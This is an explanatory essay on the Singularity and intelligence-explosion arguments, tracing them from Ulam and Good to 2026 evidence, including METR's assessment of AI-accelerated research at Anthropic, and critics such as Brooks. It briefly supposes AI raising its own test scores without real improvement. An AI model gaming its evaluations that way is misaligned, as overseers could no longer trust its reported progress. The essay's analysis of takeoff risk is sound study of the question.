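# The Singularity of popular imagination and the limits of today's robots

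## What the Singularity is said to be, and what it assumes

The technological Singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast and too great for people to predict or control. Most accounts centre on artificial intelligence. The argument is that once AI can do the work of improving AI, each improvement speeds up the next in a runaway process. This process, called the intelligence explosion, is a possible cause of a Singularity rather than another name for one.

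In the popular picture, the machine that has become much cleverer than people also has a robot body, or millions of them, and can cook, build, nurse and fight at least as well as anyone alive. Films and advertisements have added robots to the Singularity for so long that the addition is easy to miss, but it has its own history and needs its own evidence.

By 2026 some AI leaders were describing the Singularity as a present event rather than a forecast. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the world was now in the singularity, and Elon Musk also claimed that it had arrived. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills". Whether any of them is right depends a good deal on which Singularity they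 mean, because the writers who made the term famous defined it differently.

### From an obituary to an explosion

The use of "singularity" to describe technological change goes back to an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the resulting changes in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is no longer well behaved. For example, 1/x grows past every limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero.

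The whole remark about the singularity is that one sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date. It follows a remark about whether future civilisations will still care for abstract science. Ulam put that earlier remark in quotation marks but not the one about the singularity, so the famous wording may well be Ulam's own.

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the mechanism in a 1959 report on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. He wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The passage, which Stafforini reproduces, then describes a world where machines handle all the problems of science and technology and nobody needs to work.

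Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant faster than ever before. Good allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful for finding information, translating, and writing poetry that gifted people would think uninspired, but he bet that they would not.

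Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed all this into a few lines that later writers quote again and again. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better designers of machines.
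4. Repeat this, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, mostly because they follow largely from the definition. The fourth needs more support, because if each improvement is harder for the machines to make than the one before, the series can slow down or level off instead of exploding. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen but did not argue the point further.

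He also called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they repeat the line.

### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's curve

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) made the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity's defining event and expected it within thirty years. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but argued that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

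AI was one of four routes he described. In the other three, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He thought that strengthening human minds with computers was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

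He expects the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would open a gap like the one between people and animals. How much this would speed up progress depends on how many of the problems involved can be simulated by a mind. A new drug, for example, still has to be tested in real patients, and faster thinking would not shorten the time they take to recover.

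Unpredictability followed from this, and it is the part of the idea that is most Vinge's own. Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future", because nobody can write convincingly about minds greater than their own. He also distinguished what he called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong kind that differs in quality and is much harder to imagine. If he was wrong, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never became aware.

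The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued from a trend rather than from a machine, as Good had. Each stage of evolution, and then of technology, supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. He illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than one per cent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, but seven doublings multiply them 128 times, and he returns to find the whole lake covered. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

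The evidence is a set of charts of great events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, on which the gaps between events shrink steadily. But people may list more recent events because they remember them better, which would produce much the same pattern. Kurzweil answers that he combined fifteen lists and found the same trend, but all fifteen come from modern authors, who share the same vantage point. The name is also odd, because an exponential curve, unlike 1/x, never reaches a singularity. Kurzweil concedes that the growth rates stay finite and would look like a rupture in history only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

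Enhancement matters here because Kurzweil's story ends with humans and machines merging until they are no longer distinct. He kept this ending in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he expects brain–computer interfaces to add layers of virtual neurons, running in the cloud, to the human cortex around 2045. Smith, writing for the Times of Israel, quotes Kurzweil's definitions of the Singularity from both books. The expected expansion of human intelligence fell from a factor of trillions in the earlier book to one of millions in the later. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* notes that many other futurists use the term for the moment when AI becomes able to replicate and improve without human guidance.

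A person can accept one version of the Singularity and reject another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2007, arguing that the definitions conflict. Kurzweil's smooth curve, which he extends decades ahead, is hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing, and harder still with Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what comes after the Singularity.

### How the idea got a robot body

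Robots play very little part in these arguments, and Vinge's makes no use of them. Good mentioned them in 1962, but as a by-product of the main machines, which would design "low-grade robots" whose bodies continually took instructions from brains housed elsewhere. He expected these robots to cause unemployment.

*In Pursuit of the Mechanical Man* recounts that Karel Čapek coined the word "robot" in 1920. Hipple notes in *Encounters with Emergent Deities* that serious forecasting about AI began only in the middle of the century. By then the mechanical man was a stock figure in fiction, so people could easily picture the new idea as a robot.

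For a while the two images competed. *The Mind of the Machine*, a December 1968 Playboy essay, introduced readers to Alan Turing's test, in which a person converses by teleprinter with something unseen and tries to decide whether it is human. The machine in that test has no body. HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released the same year, doesn't really have one either. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted Good about computing.

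The press preferred to write about machines it could photograph. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which he described as looking like an ice-cream wagon in need of paint, with a contraption of lenses and cables on top. The headline nevertheless called it a person and a machine with a mind of its own. *The Terminator* (1984) completely merges machine intelligence with robots. In the film, a defence computer becomes intelligent, turns on humanity and hunts the survivors with machines in human shape.

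Companies and governments found the image useful too. In 2003 the Japanese humanoid ASIMO walked into a state dinner in front of the Japanese and Czech prime ministers, shook hands with one of them and laid flowers at a statue of Čapek. Guests at such an event have to guess how much the robot worked out for itself. A person who could do those things could also do many others, so it is natural to assume the robot can too.

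Kurzweil's vocabulary made it easier to read the Singularity as a prediction about physical robots. In his 2005 book, the most powerful of the coming revolutions is "R", for robotics, and it consists of "human-level robots" whose intelligence far exceeds that of people. Battista (2007) repeated the sentence for blog readers under the title *The Impending Robot Revolution*, which encourages the same reading. Yet the book's heading for the subject is "Robotics: Strong AI", and Kurzweil (2006) had already explained in *Reinventing humanity* that by "robotic" he meant artificial intelligence in all its forms, not chiefly humanoid droids that take up physical space.

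### What the popular picture takes for granted

Put together, the popular picture rests on five assumptions. Some are in the original texts, some are later additions, and some are a mixture.

1. Intelligence is one quantity, which a machine can have more or less of. Kurzweil relies on this openly. He credits one human brain with 10^16 calculations per second and all human brains together with 10^26, and measures machines on the same scale. Good's ladder from lizard to Newton leans the same way, though his 1965 definition can do without it, since a machine might surpass people at each activity separately. Vinge had doubts. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

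2. AI can improve AI. This is Good's central claim, and Vinge took it over. Kurzweil accepts it as well, but his curve was supposedly rising long before any such machine existed.

3. Each gain speeds the next. Vinge says so outright: more intelligent entities will create still more intelligent ones in ever shorter times. Good implies it. Neither shows that later improvements will be as easy to find as earlier ones, and specialists have been hard to convince. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29 per cent thought the intelligence explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, while half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. That was before the large language models of the 2020s, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would answer today.

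4. A machine that is good at thinking is good at everything. This is mostly an addition. Good's definition covers intellectual activities, and the popular version drops the adjective. Even for purely intellectual work, Good stipulated a machine without weak spots; he did not show that a machine brilliant at one kind of thinking would be brilliant at the others.

5. Command of the physical world follows at once. Here the sources are mixed. Good in 1959 moved from clever machines to the end of work in a single sentence, and in 1962 he put a step in between, the robots that the machines would design. Kurzweil relied on nanotechnology, meaning manufacturing devices that build things from molecular fragments and could turn cheap raw materials and information into almost any product. Vinge supplied the speed, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but hardly any account of the physical means. The popular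 picture takes Vinge's speed and Kurzweil's abundance and hands the work to humanoid robots. None of the three proposed that combination.

### Research and physical work

Assumptions 4 and 5 do not distinguish between two kinds of ability. An intelligence explosion requires competence at AI research: reading results, thinking of a better method, writing the program, running it on chips and judging whether it worked. Nearly all of this can be done with a keyboard and a screen. Transforming the material world also requires competence across physical work. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* lists construction, protection, repair, cleaning and transport among the jobs that would stay in human hands even if computers took over most work with information.

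Improvements in computer chess did not make machines better at handling the pieces. *The Age of Robots*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes the state of both skills in 1993. Two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University played at grandmaster level, provided that somebody typed in the opponent's moves. Robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces on a real board.

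Good's argument has the same gap. Designing a machine is an intellectual activity, but somebody still has to make the parts and put them together. When the improvement is a better program for existing computers, making it amounts to copying a file. A new chip factory, bridge or hip replacement takes physical work. An AI could therefore in principle outdo every living AI researcher and still be unable to unblock a sink. Conversely, robots could do all the housework in a city without contributing any ideas to the design of their successors. So evidence that AI is good at research is weak evidence about robots, and a robot's ability to fold laundry is weak evidence about whether AI research can run without people.

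A robot that empties a dishwasher is enough to explain most of the vocabulary for the physical side:

- Autonomy means that the robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling it. It finds the mugs, chooses which to lift first and puts them away while the owner is out.
- Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance. Someone in another building, wearing a headset, moves its arms. On video this can look exactly like autonomy.
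- Manipulation is the handling of objects: closing the fingers around a wet glass firmly enough to hold it and gently enough not to break it.
- Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. Having learned in one kitchen, it manages next door, where the cupboards open the other way and the plates are square.
- A robot foundation model is a model that first learns from broad data, such as images, text, video and recordings of robot motion, and that engineers then adapt to particular tasks. The same model might learn the dishwasher from one set of examples and the laundry from another, much as a school-leaver brings one general education to whichever job comes up.

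Takeoff belongs to the other side, since it concerns AI as a whole. It is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. Suppose an AI matches a good engineer. The takeoff is fast if AI becomes far better than every human engineer within months, and slow if that takes a decade or more. A takeoff can also be continuous, with no sudden jump, and still take less than a year.

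## The case for a fast takeoff

Good did not show that each improvement would come sooner than the last. Later writers have tried to show this with philosophical arguments, then with an equation from growth economics, and recently with measurements from inside AI companies.

### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). By "AI" he meant AI of at least human level. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

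1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to each premise to allow for wars, disasters or a decision not to go ahead.

Chalmers defended the second premise by asking how people will reach human-level AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as better programs or better training, then extending it should take them past the human level. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method. For the third premise, he assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor ten per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But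 if each gain is half the previous one, falling from ten per cent to five and then to two and a half, intelligence levels off about a fifth above its starting point. Chalmers recognised that such diminishing returns could defeat the argument.

By "soon after" he meant within decades, so someone could accept every premise of his argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a much more sudden takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many firms. Yudkowsky's main point was that history contains no example of a process that redesigns itself. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved technology, but technology did not go back and build better brains, so the thing doing the improving stayed roughly constant. An AI that rewrites itself would change that. Yudkowsky thought its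 self-improvement should either stop quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a sudden explosion in capability. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

He illustrated this with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron released k further neutrons on average. When k was slightly below 1, the reaction died away. One more layer of material raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled every two minutes. Someone watching the pile grow layer by layer would have seen little warning of this change.

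*Foom & Doom 1* defends a recent version of the same view. It predicts that somebody will find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that this will very suddenly produce a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI, in one place, in an unprepared world. The human brain shows that such a thing can exist. Because this route depends on a future discovery, measurements of current AI do little to confirm or refute it.

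Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the debate its most common vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system starts to supply most of it, and from then on optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, that intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises, growth speeds up only if optimisation power rises faster.

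Bostrom thought a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. He reserved "fast" for a takeoff of minutes, hours or days, a much stricter standard than the usual one of months. He modeled the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. But this ratio doesn't support either speed until somebody measures recalcitrance.

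### Better software on the same chips

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), by two researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, starts from AI that can do the whole job of AI research: choosing questions, designing experiments, writing the code and testing the result. Eth and Davidson argue that better training methods, network designs and data can then make AI far more capable on existing chips. Chip production would not delay this software intelligence explosion, contrary to the usual objection from sceptics that AI would have to wait for better chips.

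Some proponents of a fast takeoff divide the process into two stages. First, AI takes over AI research, and the pace jumps because companies can run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress then either speeds up further, because better software gives a company a larger and better automated workforce, or slows down again, because the easy improvements are made first.

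A short calculation shows how these two forces combine. Let A be the level of the software, measured by the total research needed to reach it. Each doubling of A then needs twice as much research as the one before. Suppose also that each doubling of A multiplies the useful research that AI can do per month, on the same chips, by 2^r. The number r is the return on research effort: the number of doublings of the automated workforce that one doubling of total research buys. A then grows in proportion to A^r, which makes its proportional growth rate

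growth rate of A = k·A^(r−1)

where k is a constant that sets the starting pace. The next doubling needs twice the work, and a workforce 2^r times as productive does it, so it takes 2/2^r = 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

A fast takeoff depends on whether r is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.5, the second takes 4.2 months, the third three months and the fourth about two. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into about 20.5 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so progress continues but gradually slows.

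| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 61 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 0.16 | 7 months |

No real system can double infinitely many times, because r must eventually fall as the software approaches the best that a given chip can run. That limit may be a long way off. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that better software alone could have the same effect as about ten trillion times more computing power. If the recent relationship between computing power and ability continued, this would equal roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

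The rule also applies to Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. Perfectly steady exponential growth needs r to be exactly 1, as he said, but values near 1 give growth that looks steady for years. At r = 1.2 or r = 0.8, an observer would need several doublings and good measurements to be sure whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

The starting pace also matters. If automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take only about 20 months, the same as at r = 1.5 with a six-month first doubling. Davidson and colleagues accept that AI progress could become extremely fast without ever accelerating after the initial jump. So a fast takeoff does not require r to exceed 1, although it is much easier to get if r does.

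### How large is r?

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and total research effort have grown. If efficiency doubles twice while total effort doubles once, r is 2. Eth and Davidson used evidence on efficiency from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1.

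The uncertainty is very large. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that run from 0.8 to 3.5, depending on the domain. They prefer a figure of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, from a separate 2025 analysis by Davidson and Tom Houlden that adjusts for other kinds of progress. In the table above, that range corresponds to anything from seven months to 61 years. They put the chance that the software loop can sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent.

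One weakness of these estimates is that they treat research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this can't be right because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do.

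An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less computing power for each. Tadepalli estimated a return for each kind of improvement, again with 1 as the threshold. For capability he used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon of frontier models has doubled every four to seven months.

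The return on capability was 3.45, well above the threshold, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency was 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli simulated the model many times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion. Most of the disagreement is about how quickly efficiency is improving, where published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

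In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured the present loop rather than a fully automated one. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, and asked how much more productive AI research becomes when a model gains one point. By their analysis, research productivity must rise by at least 15 per cent per point for the acceleration to sustain itself. A rough calculation from engineers' reported productivity put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which write and test software on their own. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain its own acceleration in September 2026, but it was growing stronger.

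It makes sense that these results differ, because Tadepalli extrapolates from trends in capability and efficiency, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate mostly from what AI does for human engineers today. A loop that still includes people can be too weak to produce runaway progress, even if it would be strong enough without them.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on the loop inside a leading company comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

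The staff had an unusual amount of evidence: test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, records of who had contributed what, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and interviews with about fifteen employees. The central figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings about two years of progress at the old pace. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, from before the newest internal models, was 1.7.

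METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps 80 per cent. That figure is a share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. METR thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce each model, did not explain the change. People were still running the research. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

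The figure of two depends considerably on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warned that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look faster by comparison. However, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes understated the gain in practical usefulness.

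Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research and said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

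Employees gave much higher numbers, estimating in informal Slack polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. A July note by METR (2026) is more useful. Researchers at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half their time and the new code was as good as the old, then under a standard economic model each researcher's total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

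Tadepalli (2026) also challenges METR's 80 per cent in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He points out that researchers use computing power to test ideas, separately from the power used to train the final models. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more of this research compute. He adopts a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. When Tadepalli counts a matching increase in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

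The same model can be used to check the Slack polls. If researchers had worked twelve times as fast, progress would have been almost four times as fast even without extra compute, about twice what METR measured.

A doubled pace does not prove that an explosion has begun. Any useful research tool speeds up its users, and a single speed-up can happen even if r is well below 1. Anthropic has not tested whether the pace keeps rising when staff and computing power stay fixed, which would be the test of an explosion. METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress within twelve months and found no evidence of major ones, but it changed its view several times during the work and had little confidence in its conclusion.

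Still, the report surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Forecasts, and the comparison with mathematics

Some forecasters had shortened their timelines well before METR's report. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

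METR's report then moved many people towards earlier dates. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Since the forecast rests on one company's own record, it is better read as an interpretation of evidence like METR's than as independent support for it.

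Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has a different reason to expect a sudden change. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he observes that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI will improve at AI research in the same way because, as in mathematics, a model can try something, get a clear result and try again thousands of times. Much of the progress in AI research also comes from persistence and from combining ideas from neighbouring areas, both of which AI does very well.

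He also argues that AI would speed up progress enormously even if it only equalled the best human researchers in quality. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and needs no nights or weekends off, so one automated researcher could do perhaps fifty times as much in a week.

The comparison fits parts of AI research where results are easy to measure, such as whether a change to a training program lowers the model's error or whether new code runs faster on a chip. But a computer can check a finished proof quickly, while testing a new training method may require a large training run that takes weeks. There is also no automatic way to check which experiments are worth running, and an improvement on a test may not carry over to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. In their model, AI could become very good at raising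 its own scores while improving much less at the work people want from it.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam's September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, reports that in the middle of 2026 OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on internal research tasks that a person could finish in under fifteen minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly fifteen minutes, while a leading model had reached three hours at the same success rate on METR's standard software tasks. In Anthropic's figures for the period, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

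Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than the tests suggest. Patel's supporters can answer that mathematics looked similarly hard for AI until shortly before AI overtook the mathematicians. METR's findings also lean against Naam's conclusion, since AI that could not finish research alone still seems to have sped it up considerably.

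### If ideas get harder to find

The most persistent objection to a fast takeoff is that research becomes harder as it advances. The philosopher David Thorstad raises it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Supporters of the hypothesis predict growth that accelerates over many orders of magnitude, and he thinks they have offered far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. In most fields, each new discovery takes more effort than the last. A process can go no faster than its slowest step, and progress eventually meets physical limits. Even exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in ability, as with the playing strength of chess programs. In Thorstad's view, neither Chalmers's assumption of proportionate gains nor Bostrom's account of recalcitrance overcomes these problems.

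Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the historical pace of improvement took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort, and over the same period the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times. Ideas were getting harder to find, but the return was still near 5 doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues reach the same figure for computing power per dollar. Under the growth rule, a return that high means progress would have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research themselves.

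So critics have to show that returns diminish quickly enough to push r below 1, not just that they diminish. They may well be right about software, where estimates of r cluster much closer to 1 than they do for chips.

According to Noahpinion's summary of work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas fit a model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. A supporter of the fast-takeoff view can reply that rising costs are expected while companies pay for every additional researcher, but that companies will no longer have to pay for this growth once better software enlarges the workforce at no extra cost. This reply works only to the extent that the money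 went on researchers' time rather than on experiments, which AI cannot replace as easily.

Naam accepts that AI will one day do research on its own, but he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also doubts that adding more agents can make up the difference. His paper *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* collects experiments in which many agents work on a problem in parallel. More agents solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. The growth rule assumes that a larger workforce does more useful research, so if a million copies mostly repeat one another's ideas, r is lower than an estimate based on efficiency alone would suggest. But better software can also make each copy faster or more capable, and those gains do not depend on how well the copies divide up the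 work.

One of Naam's supporting claims, that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up, now looks weak. He made it in September, two months before METR's report came out. Epoch AI finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, but it traces the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The acceleration could have come from one very good human idea, without any feedback loop.

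Diminishing returns may also eventually stop the acceleration, but too late to prevent a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strength of the loop can change, so an acceleration may begin and later stop. Suppose r stays at 1.5 for only five doublings, the first of which takes six months, and then collapses. Those five doublings would take about 17 months and leave the automated workforce roughly 180 times as productive as at the start.

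## The case for slow progress

Diminishing returns are an argument against one mechanism, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Many people expect slow progress for other reasons, because robots are hard to get working, because hospitals and factories take years to change, or because technologies usually arrive in many small pieces. These arguments predict different things, and the last is compatible with enormous change within a few years.

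### Rodney Brooks and the lessons of robotics

Rodney Brooks is one of the Singularity's most persistent critics, though he believes that human-level AI is possible in principle. He has worked on robots for almost five decades, led MIT's AI laboratory, and founded several robotics companies, including iRobot.

Brooks holds that intelligence grew out of acting in the world. In his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Rodney Brooks*, he points to how evolution "spent its time". Nearly all of that time went on creatures that could sense, move and survive, while language and reasoning arrived at the very end. He concludes that those earlier abilities are much harder to get than abstract thought. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), he listed some abilities that robots still lacked, including seeing properly, handling objects,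 and reading a book with the background knowledge that its author takes for granted. He also knew of no robot that would notice if the roof blew off the house it was in.

He also thinks people misjudge machines by judging them in a way that works well on other people. When they hear that a machine has done something, they assume it can do whatever else a person who did it could do. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee. Anyone who can describe the picture can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could join in. The image-labelling programs of the time could caption the picture but could not answer those questions. Similarly, a program written by James Slagle outperformed MIT undergraduates at first-year calculus in 1961, but it was no closer to earning a degree.

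A human-shaped body encourages this mistake. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes one of Brooks's laws of robotics, that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do. A humanoid's appearance suggests that it can do roughly everything a person can.

Brooks's 2017 essay describes the Singularity as AI that outdoes people at AI research, combined with computers that get faster forever. He calls the faith in such curves "exponentialism". Exponential growth can stop because it reaches a physical limit or because customers have enough, and sometimes the growth was never exponential. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and, after doubling every year, 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod that year held 128. People could already carry all their music, so demand for more storage had gone. Brooks puts AI among the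 processes that were never exponential, since deep learning was an isolated success that took thirty years and no law determines when the next one will come.

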